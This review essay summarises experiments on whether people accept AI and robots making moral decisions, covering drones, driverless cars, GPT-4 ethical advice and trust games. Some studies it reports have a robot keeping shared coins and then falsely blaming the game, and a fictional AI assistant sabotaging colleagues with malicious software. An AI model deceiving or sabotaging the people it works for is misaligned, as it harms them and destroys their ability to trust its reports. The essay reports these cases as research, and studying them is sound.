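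The four earlier experiments were more favourable to AI. For example, 299 people rated a bank at 5.24 out of 7 when an AI checked its ethics and 4.21 when a human did. But the human was one of the bank's executives, and participants had read that executives' pay depended on profits, so the AI was being compared with someone who had a reason to cheat. The AI's lead disappeared in the fifth experiment, which replaced the executive with Everett. Participants in that experiment also compared the two directly, which may have contributed.

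Nyilasy and colleagues tried to confirm the role of motives by telling some of another 601 participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. If a lack of ulterior motives explains the AI's lead, this information should have removed it. The lead in willingness to buy hardly changed, at 0.30 points with the information and 0.32 without. However, participants still suspected the human of worse motives than the AI even after this information, so the test provides little evidence either way.

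Participants assumed the AI had no ulterior motives because it was a machine, before it had done anything. Siegrist's washing machine cannot deceive its owner for the same reason. This assumption may help people accept AI as an inspector, but it isn't evidence that a record of good conduct would increase acceptance.

### Machines that decide to kill

Autonomous weapons are a hard case for the ethical view because some opponents reject them on principle, including any that would kill fewer civilians. Bigman and Gray quote a campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which holds that decisions about violent force "must not be delegated to machines".

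In the main military experiment, 485 people read about an American drone over Baghdad that detects a man in a crowded suburb who resembles a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. In one version, the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. In the other, it kills him and slightly injures a few civilians.

Averaged over both endings, participants rated the colonel at 3.53 and the computer, CompNet, at 1.90. The successful strike raised ratings by 0.71 points overall but didn't significantly narrow the gap between the colonel and the computer. The story described CompNet as totally lacking in compassion, which might have turned people against it. But when the researchers repeated an earlier experiment on the failed strike without mentioning compassion, the gap was still 1.12 points, compared with 1.28 before.

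The story doesn't describe CompNet as more accurate than the colonel or better at sparing civilians, so it can't show how many people would object to a superior weapon. In the surgery experiment, 28% still rejected a computer that was much better than the doctor. The figure for weapons could well be higher, since the gap between human and machine was about twice as large for the missile strike as for the operation. Greater accuracy also doesn't help the man in the missile's path the way a better decision about surgery helps the patient.

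### A good choice by the wrong chooser

*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) found that the objection can disappear when researchers ask people to rate a choice that has already been made. In the first experiment, 529 people read about drivers who could not avoid hitting one of two groups of pedestrians, and rated each driver's choice from one to five stars. On average, they rated AI drivers no differently from human ones. Hiroshima University's *Researchers study society's readiness for AI ethical decision making* summarises the published version of the study.

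Participants then said how far they agreed that either experienced drivers or AI should be allowed to make such decisions, and on this question they were more negative about AI. But the difference disappeared in one version of the question, which told people to separate their own view from society's. The researchers conclude that individuals are not themselves averse to AI making these decisions, and that their answers partly reflect what they think society wants.

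The star ratings are weaker evidence than they seem about whether people object to machines making moral decisions, because they measure whether the driver made the right choice, not whether a machine should be choosing. Someone could give a car five stars for hitting one person instead of three and still think that no car should make that choice. The ratings do count against the idea that people judge a choice more harshly because a machine made it. But Bigman and Gray asked about the right to decide, and their participants objected even after reading about a specific decision that turned out well.

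The vanishing difference is a bigger problem for them. Each participant answered one of six versions of the direct question, with about 90 people per version. Comparing two groups of that size would often miss a difference smaller than d = 0.4, but would almost certainly detect one as large as the 1.60 that Bigman and Gray found for driving. So a moderate private objection may remain, but people's beliefs about what others think probably account for much of the public objection. The instruction to set society aside may also have led participants to think society was wrong, and so made them sound more tolerant than they are.

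In the second experiment, 563 people rated only AI drivers. Some first read that their government had decided to let AI make ethical decisions on the road, and others voted on the idea in an imaginary referendum that always passed. Raising the subject improved ratings of the AI's choices in Japan and the United States and worsened them in Bolivia and India. Hiroshima University attributes this to differences in trust in government, though four countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Participants who opposed the idea rated the AI's choices more favourably if they had been able to vote, even though they lost, and less favourably if the government had imposed it. Some resistance to machines making moral decisions may therefore come from people feeling that they had no say in the matter.

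## What happens when people see or are told of an AI's ethical conduct?

Most experiments on machines making moral decisions gave participants only a few sentences about what the machine decided. Chatbots can now explain a moral judgement at length, so researchers can show people the reasoning and test whether this makes them more willing to rely on a machine.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They chose dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so that it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training, and gave it one of his replies to imitate so that the two sets of answers would be similar in style.

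In a pilot, 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 online participants judged answers by GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who had written them. Some rated single answers for usefulness and scored the two about the same. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the online participants (59.6%). The academics and clergy (55.5%) and the students (51.3%) were too close to an even split to show a real preference.

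The main experiment was a registered report, which means the journal approved the plan before the researchers collected data. It had 642 participants in three groups, and each person considered five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would want advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% | 27.4% |
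| The dilemma and both answers, labelled | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, unlabelled | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.3% | 53.7% |

People's preference for a human fell by 19 percentage points when they could read the answers, and by another seven when they could not tell who had written them.

### What the label costs

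The seven-point difference is the more trustworthy of the two because those groups read the same answers and faced the same question, with only the labels differing. After accounting for each person judging several dilemmas, the odds of choosing the AI were 1.38 times as high without labels as with them. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments. The raw percentages give a similar ratio, 1.32.

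Meincke and colleagues also had participants rate each answer's usefulness from 1 to 7. These are the averages implied by their regression:

| | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Appiah's answers | 5.18 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4's answers | 4.90 | 5.05 |

The labels raised Appiah's rating by about 0.24 points and lowered GPT-4's by about 0.15, a drop small enough to be due to chance. So the labels may have raised Appiah's rating more than they lowered GPT-4's. But Appiah was an expert, and a label naming an ordinary person might have raised the rating much less.

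### What the 19 points mean

The larger drop is harder to interpret because the question changed along with the evidence. The first group said whom they would want advice from, and the others said which answer was more useful. Someone may find ChatGPT's advice about a stranger's unfaithful husband more useful and still want to talk to a person about their own marriage. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that changing the question may explain part of the drop.

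The change of question probably doesn't explain all of the 19-point rise. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading the answers. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and one was about whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had given clear instructions in all four, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The question changed for every dilemma, so that alone would not easily produce rises in some and falls in others. People seem to have been responding to the quality of the advice, but it is unclear how many of the 19 points that accounts for. A cleaner experiment would show people several labelled answers, then give them a new dilemma and ask whom they would want advice from.

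Even a clean result would concern the AI's advice, not its conduct. Someone can give good advice about honesty and still act dishonestly, so an AI's views on infidelity are weak evidence of how it would manage a hospital's waiting list. The experiment also left every decision to the reader, so the AI never acted alone.

### Preferring the AI without knowing it

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) show that the two questions can have very different answers. They gave 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. The students' passages were the best from a group of 68, while GPT-4's were its first attempts.

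Participants compared pairs of passages, one written by GPT-4 and one by a student, and almost none suspected that a machine was involved. On average, they judged GPT-4 the more trustworthy writer in about 1.5 more pairs than they did the student, and the more intelligent in about three more. They also thought it fairer and more virtuous, though no more compassionate. When told that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified the right one more than half the time.

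Although these people had just preferred the AI's moral reasoning, and most could recognise it as the AI's, they leaned against asking a chatbot for moral advice. Their average willingness was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some may not have realised that the passages they preferred were the computer's. Aharoni and colleagues didn't ask about willingness beforehand, so it may have been even lower before people read the passages.

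A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to GPT-4's style. The Ethicist pilot gives this some support, because GPT-4's lead was modest when it imitated its rival's style. But that rival was a professional philosopher, which could also explain the modest lead. Meincke and colleagues cite other research in which people rated ethical advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as more trustworthy and correct than advice from a representative sample of people. GPT-4o's advice also did better than The Ethicist's. In several experiments, then, people rated AI's moral reasoning highly when they didn't know where it came from.

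People may credit humans for an AI's ethical conduct. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read answers to dilemmas written by humans and by two older models in the GPT-3.5 family. They guessed who had written each answer, earning a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed with the AI's answers more often than with the human ones. But they agreed less often with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them.

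Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. However, they recorded what people believed about the source instead of randomly assigning it, so participants may have concluded that a human wrote an answer because they found it sensible. Either way, the AI would get little credit for its good answers. This matters less for most autonomous AI, because people usually know it is a machine, as passengers in a driverless taxi do. And when Meincke and colleagues labelled the answers truthfully, the AI lost only seven points.

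Some people give an AI no credit for its advice even when they know the advice came from an AI and agree with it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, quotes a participant who said the robot "does not know moral correctness". Others thought its suggestion was well informed but did not trust its moral reasoning. When they followed its advice, they gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

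### Telling people that a car has integrity

The researchers who argue that people credit driverless cars with integrity tested this in four American studies with 3,937 participants. These studies were about accepting a machine that acts alone, unlike the studies of advice.

The first study surveyed 455 people about their support for policies such as allowing the sale of driverless cars. Age, gender, income, education and politics explained 13% of the variance in support, and knowledge and experience of automated driving added 2%. Perceived risks, perceived benefits and general feelings about the cars added 63%. Trust in the cars, which entered the regression last, added another 3%. This is a strict test of trust, because any variance it shares with the earlier factors is attributed to them. Someone who trusts a car probably also feels good about it and considers it less risky.

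In the next two studies, the researchers asked 1,691 people about driverless cars and 853 about aeroplanes. They asked about competence and integrity separately, for both the vehicle and its manufacturer. The integrity questions were whether people would trust the vehicle, or its manufacturer, to do the right thing and have good intentions.

| Belief | Willingness to ride in a driverless car | Willingness to fly |
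|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is competent | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| The vehicle has integrity | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The manufacturer is competent | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| The manufacturer has integrity | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

Each coefficient is the change, in points on a seven-point scale, associated with one extra point on the belief. The regressions also control for age, gender, education, politics and familiarity with the technology. Integrity predicts willingness to ride in a driverless car nearly as well as competence does. It does not predict willingness to ride in an aeroplane, perhaps because aeroplanes have pilots or because people are used to flying.

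People may still care who builds the car, even though the figure for the manufacturer's integrity is only 0.01. If an honest company makes people trust its cars, the regression attributes that effect to the car. A passenger who trusts a car "to do the right thing" may also mean only that it will stop at red lights, so some of the 0.31 may be a further effect of competence.

The last study, an experiment with 938 people, is the most direct test so far of whether messages about a machine's integrity affect its acceptance. Each participant read one of eight messages, which described either a driverless car or its manufacturer as high or low in integrity and high or low in competence. High integrity meant caring about passengers' safety and the public interest, and being open and transparent. High competence meant being skilled, knowledgeable and technically sound. The low versions claimed the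 opposite.

| Outcome | Low-integrity message | High-integrity message | Effect of integrity (d) | Effect of competence (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ride (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Support for policies (1 to 6) | 3.77 | 4.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The effect sizes come from the published F statistics. For two groups of equal size, d is twice the square root of F divided by its error degrees of freedom, so the effect of integrity on willingness to ride is 2 × √(16.27 / 931) = 0.26. With an effect of this size, if 50% of the people who read the low-integrity messages were willing to ride, about 60% of those who read the high-integrity messages would be.

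So integrity matters, but no more than competence. Competence may even matter more for messages about the car, where it raised willingness by 0.60 points, compared with integrity's average of 0.42, although a gap that small could be due to chance. Competence had no significant effect when the message was about the manufacturer, while integrity had similar effects in both cases. Integrity also worked as well for a competent car or company as for an incompetent one. The results didn't support the study's prediction that competence would matter only when integrity was low.

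The experiment had no neutral group, so the 0.42-point difference could be a gain from reading that a car is caring and open, or a loss from reading that it is neither. Few companies would advertise a car as not caring about its passengers' safety, so the gain matters more in practice. If most of the difference comes from the low-integrity messages putting people off, praising a car's integrity would achieve much less than 0.42 points.

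The messages also changed people's beliefs about the cars more than their willingness to ride in them. Compared with the low-integrity messages, the high-integrity ones raised integrity ratings by 1.15 points for the car and 1.70 for the manufacturer, and raised willingness to ride by about a third as much. A public record of good behaviour would have to improve the cars' reputation a great deal to have a similar effect, and people may find it more or less believable than a paragraph in a survey.

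That paragraph was also only a claim, since nobody in the experiment saw a car do anything. The researchers advise against telling customers that a car has integrity, which they consider misleading. They suggest that cars demonstrate it instead, for example by giving cyclists plenty of room and telling passengers why. This would be a good test of demonstrated conduct, but they did not run it.

The competence messages may also have worked partly by making the AI seem to have more integrity. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, who expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, though not more moral than humans.

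### Calling AI "trustworthy"

Companies and governments often promise "trustworthy AI". Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the phrase's effect. They had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then answer questions about AI that assists drivers. According to the "trustworthy" guidelines, such AI should care about ethical norms.

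Those who read it agreed more that AI in cars cares about people's well-being. They also expected the technology to be easier to learn to use, but that result was barely statistically significant and was one of eight comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. They were no more likely to say they would use the technology, and felt no more positive about it. The results are consistent with only a very small gain in willingness to use it, of about d = 0.13 at most.

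The comparison group read promises of reliability, which is a kind of competence, so its message was favourable too. Ethical promises did no better than these, but they may still be useful. The experiment with car messages had a similar result. Both experiments count against the strongest form of the ethical view, which is that ethics raises acceptance more than competence does.

### Good by whose standards?

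People disagree about what good conduct is, which limits how many of them an AI can win over by behaving well. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people judged a human or robot adviser who recommended that someone facing a dilemma either act or do nothing. Moral trust averaged 4.41 out of 7 for advisers who recommended acting and 3.80 for those who recommended doing nothing. This gap was larger than the one in overall trust between humans (4.49) and robots (4.08). An adviser's recommendation can evidently affect trust more than whether the adviser is a machine, as Myers and Everett also found.

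Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people trusted an AI's verdict more, thought it fairer and were more willing to act on it when it matched their existing beliefs. A record of ethical decisions on a contested subject could therefore please some people and put off others.

Even a refusal to do harm doesn't always help. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with an AI about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma, which for some was a matter of life and death. The chatbot either accepted harm to one person to save more people or refused to harm anyone.

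Participants credited the chatbot with slightly more moral emotion when it accepted the harm. Zhang suggests they saw this as concern for saving lives rather than cold calculation. But in Myers and Everett's experiments, people often suspected AI of calculating and sometimes trusted an adviser more for refusing to accept harm. The two sets of experiments differ in country, dilemmas and measures, so culture is only one possible explanation for the different results.

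Tone mattered mainly in combination with the situation. People found the warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake, and the formal one more morally capable when lives were at stake, especially if it accepted a sacrifice. An AI could therefore seem more or less ethical depending on how it talked, even if it made the same choices. This suggests that good conduct alone may not earn an AI a good reputation, and that companies can improve its reputation more cheaply by changing its tone than by improving its conduct.

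### Robots that refuse and robots that play fair

In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe order. The robot obeys, refuses because people could get hurt, or refuses and proposes a safer alternative. Average trust was 2.84 out of 7 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused because of the risk to people, and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

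These differences of more than three points are far larger than any effect of the car messages. But the comparison was with a robot about to injure someone, so a large gap is unsurprising. Participants did not also read about a robot carrying out a harmless order, so we cannot tell how much of the gap came from admiration for the refusal and how much from alarm at the obedience. The robot that refused also overruled its user, so someone who mainly fears losing control of machines might trust its judgement and still prefer a robot that cannot refuse.

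Researchers have an ethical reason for using stories instead of live robots. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), which studied how a robot should respond to immoral requests, had its 81 participants watch videos of scripted scenes. It explains that having them ask a robot to do something they believed to be wrong would have been unethical.

*Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports an experiment in which a robot called Nao either supported the players of a game equally or favoured one of them early or late in the game. Moral trust in Nao averaged 4.21 when it was fair, 2.55 when it was unfair early and 2.64 when it was unfair late. Performance trust depended partly on who benefited, averaging 5.00 among participants Nao had favoured and 4.38 among those who had seen it favour the other player.

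Participants could also answer that a quality did not apply to Nao, and they did so for about 41% of the moral qualities but only 5% of the performance qualities. The averages for moral trust therefore leave out many answers from people who doubted that a robot could have such qualities. Some members of the public evidently share Siegrist's view that a machine cannot have integrity, and fair behaviour is unlikely to raise their trust in a robot's integrity.

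There is little evidence on robots making amends. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot first damaged people's trust and then tried to repair it. Trust recovered somewhat afterwards, but technical problems left only 14 people in the analysis.

### Trusting a fair machine with money

The best evidence that people reward good conduct by a machine comes from games with real money. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, had 3,761 people play such a game, in which some players were bots. A Helper receives money and either splits it equally with a Beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all. A Punisher can then give up some of their own money to make a selfish Helper lose half of the Helper's money.

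Next, a Trustor, who is always human, decides how much of their own money to send to the Helper. The researchers triple this amount, and the Helper decides how much to give back. Sending money to a bot is therefore a small-scale form of accepting autonomous AI, because the bot makes a decision that affects the sender, with nobody to approve or overrule it.

Trustors sent 68% of their money to human Helpers who had shared and 14% to those who had not, so sharing increased trust in humans by 54 percentage points. It increased trust in bots by 45 points, about five-sixths as much. Punishing selfish humans increased trust in bots by 19 points and in humans by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

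Participants gave these rewards although they didn't think bots want anything. In a separate survey, they mostly disagreed that a bot in the game would feel a desire for money (26 out of 100), but tended to agree that it would behave as if it did (65). People can apparently treat a machine's fairness as a guide to its future behaviour without believing that it means well. But they seemed to find it a less reliable guide than a human's fairness. When explaining their decisions, 41% of Trustors paired with humans treated the Helper's behaviour as a signal, compared with 31% of those paired with bots.

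Makovi and colleagues also tested whether telling people about shared norms would narrow the gap. About a year later, they invited some Trustors back and told them that 93% of people thought Helpers should share. Among those who believed this and played with bot Helpers, sharing earned the bots 55 points instead of 44. This result is uncertain, because a further experiment that compared people assigned to read such a message with people who were not found no clear benefit for bots.

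The game probably exaggerates the effect of good conduct, for two reasons. First, Trustors stated both how much they would send if the Helper shared and how much if it did not, which drew their attention to the contrast. Second, the 45-point gap is between fair bots and selfish ones. A bot with no record would presumably fall between the two, so the gain from fairness alone would be less than 45 points.

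In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 975 participants chose between human and AI partners after seeing how they behaved. They found that participants learned to prefer trustworthy AI. This goes beyond tolerating a machine, since participants could have chosen a human. However, some people may like a trustworthy AI partner because it is easy to take advantage of. Bazazi (2025) notes in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* that people are often less willing to cooperate with AI than with humans and more likely to exploit it.

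### How close the experiments come

The table ranks the main experiments by how close they come to letting people watch an autonomous system behave well.

| Rank | Experiment | What people saw or read | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jiang and colleagues | How human and AI partners behaved | Choice of partner |
| 2 | Makovi and colleagues | A bot's decision to share money or keep it | Money entrusted to the bot |
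| 3 | *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* | A robot supporting players fairly or unfairly | Trust ratings |
| 4 | *When Robots Say No* | Stories about a robot obeying or refusing an unsafe order | Trust ratings |
| 5 | Zhang and Zhao | A chat, then the AI's choice in an imaginary dilemma | Ratings of trust and moral capacity |
| 6 | Meincke and colleagues | An AI's ethical advice | Preferred adviser or answer |
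| 7 | Aharoni and colleagues | Anonymous moral reasoning | Ratings of quality, willingness to ask for advice |
| 8 | The driverless car messages | Claims about a car's or company's character | Willingness to ride, support for policies |
| 9 | Dorsch and Deroy | Guidelines for "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI | Attitudes, intention to use |

The effects tend to be larger near the top, but this isn't good evidence that actions persuade people better than words. The studies near the top also measured attitudes to the particular robot or bot that had behaved well, and often compared it with one that had behaved badly. Those near the bottom measured acceptance of a whole technology.

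The experiments that measured willingness to ride or support for policies used only written claims, while those that showed behaviour measured trust ratings or choices in a game. None of them showed people an autonomous system making good decisions in a setting such as driving, lending or hiring, and then measured whether they would use it, let it decide or support policies that permit it. The experiments also didn't measure spillover from one system to another, so they can't show whether ethical behaviour by an autonomous taxi would make anyone more willing to accept an AI that assesses loans.

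## Does misconduct lose more acceptance than good conduct gains?

An AI system that makes a million decisions and behaves well in 99.99% of them still misbehaves 100 times, and those 100 decisions are the most likely to make the news. If a breach loses much more acceptance than a good act gains, even an excellent record may only protect the acceptance AI already has, without winning over people who are uneasy now.

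Testing whether misconduct loses more acceptance than good conduct gains requires three groups of people, who see an AI behave well, badly or unremarkably. The unremarkable group is the baseline for measuring both the gain and the loss. Most of the experiments on good conduct had no baseline group, and the main experiments on misconduct had no group that saw good conduct, so the evidence on this question is indirect.

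### Why a breach could count for more

*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, summarises an explanation from research on trust between people. Skilled people sometimes fail, so one failure doesn't prove someone incompetent. But people expect an honest person never to cheat, and they know that dishonest people behave honestly when it benefits them. A single dishonest act is therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty than honest behaviour is of honesty.

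Suppose an honest AI deceives its user in one conversation out of 1,000, a dishonest AI does so in one out of five, and someone thinks a new AI is equally likely to be either. An honest conversation multiplies the odds that the AI is honest by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25, which raises the probability from 50% to 56%. A deception divides the odds by 200, which lowers the probability from 50% to 0.5%. It would then take 24 honest conversations to bring the probability back to 50%.

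With competence, by contrast, a few successes can outweigh a failure. If a good forecaster is right 70% of the time and a poor one 50%, a correct forecast multiplies the odds that the forecaster is good by 1.4, and a wrong one divides them by about 1.7. Two correct forecasts therefore more than make up for one wrong one.

The figure of 24 honest conversations depends on how often people think an honest AI would deceive someone by accident. If they think this happens in one conversation in 20, about eight honest conversations are enough. People who regard AI as error-prone may therefore forgive a breach more easily than people who expect it to be flawless.

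### The robot that kept its coins

To compare bad character with bad performance, researchers have to make both do the same damage. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) does this with a computer game in which a person and a robot search for hidden targets, and the person can't see what the robot is doing. A robot that performs badly collects targets that lose the team 100 points. A selfish robot collects targets that also lose the team 100 points but add 100 to its own score. After each round, before seeing the robot's score, the person decides whether to include it.

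Nagy used another version of the game from Robinette's group, with seven rounds. In each round, the player and a robot called Pepper separately searched a maze for coins, then chose whether to share them with the team or keep them. The team's score for the round was based on the product of their two finds, and was zero unless both shared. Pepper shared its coins in the first three rounds. In the last four, it either found nothing to share or found coins and kept them. Either way, the team scored nothing and players who kept sharing lost their own coins, so players had the same financial reason to stop sharing in both cases.

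The table shows the percentage of players who kept their own coins, among about 50 people whose robot sent no message about its failures.

| Round | Pepper found nothing | Pepper kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (players had not yet seen a failure) | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 17% | 39% |
| 6 | 4% | 46% |
| 7 | 22% | 61% |

Nagy's test found no significant difference here, but it compared the percentages for each round without accounting for how many people each one represented. In the last round, 17 of 28 players kept their coins when Pepper was selfish, compared with 5 of 23 when it was unsuccessful. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 100 experiments. The difference was also significant across all 217 players in the study, most of whom received messages from Pepper.

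Players rated Pepper's honesty from 1 to 7 after every round, and the ratings started near the top. The average fell to 3.00 after one selfish round, but was 5.86 after one round in which Pepper found nothing. The three rounds of sharing evidently did little to protect Pepper's rating, though three 30-second rounds are a short record.

The selfish act also lowered players' ratings of Pepper's performance. By the last round, they rated the selfish robot at 3.88 and the unsuccessful one at 3.91, although the selfish robot had found 16 coins in four rounds and the other none. They still recognised its skill, rating its competence at 5.05 in a questionnaire after the game, compared with 3.90 for the unsuccessful robot. Nagy suggests that players had begun to count being a good teammate as part of performance.

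Overall trust was similar for the two robots, at 3.62 for the selfish one and 3.81 for the unsuccessful one. This did not replicate the finding by Robinette's group that selfishness did more damage overall. The best-supported conclusion is that selfishness makes people less willing to cooperate with a robot than incompetence does, and much less likely to think it honest.

Nagy's experiment can't show whether trust recovers, because Pepper never went back to sharing. Pepper's honesty ratings kept falling, from an average of 3.90 in round five to 3.25 in round seven across the full study. The asymmetry would matter much less if trust returned after ten good rounds than if it never returned.

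### Apologies, excuses and promises

The experiment tested whether a robot can regain favour through its messages. After each failure, Pepper apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or sent no message. At the end, players rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to work with it again.

| Message | After finding nothing | After keeping its coins |
|---|---|---|
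| Apology | 3.43 | 1.77 |
| Denial | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 2.92 | 2.64 |
| Compensation | 5.05 | 2.84 |
| None | 4.00 | 2.62 |

Players were less willing to work with the selfish robot again whichever message it sent. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a journal article on the experiment, calls compensation the most effective repair strategy. Compensation did significantly better than an apology, but not significantly better than no message. After selfish acts, players' trust in Pepper's morals was lower with compensation (2.46) than with no message (3.09), though this gap may be due to chance. Each group had only 14 to 28 people.

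The compensation also consisted of promises, such as finding extra coins in the next round, and Pepper's behaviour did not change after either the promises or the apologies. Across both kinds of failure, players rated Pepper's honesty at 2.77 when it apologised and 3.99 when it sent no message, a significant difference. Players probably saw an apology followed by three more offences as another lie. The experiment is good evidence that apologies and promises don't repair trust while the misconduct continues, but it doesn't show what a sincere apology would do after a single breach.

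Denial had the highest rating in the selfish column, though not by a reliable margin. Pepper denied responsibility by blaming the game for a choice Pepper had made, so any trust it regained this way came from a further deception.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, consider selfish robots unrealistic because robots don't feel greed. They think a robot is more likely to lose trust by putting another goal ahead of a person's safety. In their simulated military mission, a human or robotic partner led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

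Explaining the error restored belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice restored belief only in the partner's ability. The results were similar for human and robotic partners, so people didn't seem to hold the choice against a robot more than against a person.

However, participants learned from the explanation itself that the partner had knowingly put them at risk. It may have failed to restore trust because it gave them a new reason for distrust. Pepper's explanations have the same problem. In one, Pepper said it had found many coins and "wanted to keep them for myself". An honest explanation can reassure people that an error wasn't meant to cause harm, but it confirms that a bad choice was deliberate.

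Ethical failures are harder to repair than technical ones. A developer can fix a faulty sensor and show that it now works. To show that a system's priorities have changed, the developer needs people to watch how it behaves when the same conflict comes up again.

### From one AI to all of them

Misconduct would lose still more acceptance if people blamed every AI for the behaviour of one. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this in two vignette experiments with American participants. In one version, an office assistant, either human or AI, installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffered and many of them got into trouble. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing notable happened.

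Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and did the same for a wider group. In the first experiment (720 people), that group was chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second (684 people), the assistant was named Ezal, and the group was all AIs or all humans.

| Experiment | Whom or what participants rated | Neutral act | Sabotage | Increase |
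|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| 1 | Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| 1 | The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| 1 | Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| 2 | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| 2 | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 (not significant) |

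Reading about sabotage by Ezal, an imaginary AI assistant, lowered people's opinions of all AIs by about two-fifths as much as it lowered their opinions of Ezal. The effect on opinions of all AIs has a d of about 0.8, calculated from the published standard errors, which is large for a short story. When Ezal was a human instead, the sabotage had almost no effect on opinions of humanity.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all alike but know from experience how much humans vary. The first experiment fits this explanation, because it compared chatbots with human assistants, a narrower group than all humans, and the spillover did not differ significantly between the two. Participants also had a low opinion of humans to begin with, so AI had more reputation to lose. Even after reading about the sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally (3.61)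 than humans (4.15).

The ratings measure what people expect of AI, not whether they would use it. In the driverless car experiment, the messages changed beliefs about a car's integrity about three times as much as they changed willingness to ride, so Ezal's sabotage could affect acceptance by much less than 0.8. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, and the effect may fade.

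Manoli and colleagues did not test good acts. If people see AIs as all alike, a good act by one should improve opinions of the others too. Research on human groups gives some reason to expect this, since friendly contact with one member of an unfamiliar group often improves people's view of the whole group. But if people think good behaviour is normal for a machine, they may learn little from it, as in the example with 24 honest conversations. An experiment could test this by adding a third version of the story in which Ezal goes out of its way to protect its colleagues' work.

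Spillover also occurs after failures that aren't moral. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures in government services, including law enforcement and benefit allocation. People generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. For example, when an algorithm made a mistake in a welfare programme, they thought worse of other algorithms with similar responsibilities. Here too, people saw algorithms as more like one another than humans are.

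A developer whose system has always behaved ethically can therefore lose acceptance because of another company's misconduct or a mistake in a benefits office. The developer also has less reason to invest in good conduct if competitors benefit from the resulting reputation and can also ruin it.

### Less outrage, and less praise

Research on discrimination seems to contradict the idea that people are harder on machines. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. An earlier manuscript, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, attributes this to people's belief that machines have no motive to be prejudiced.

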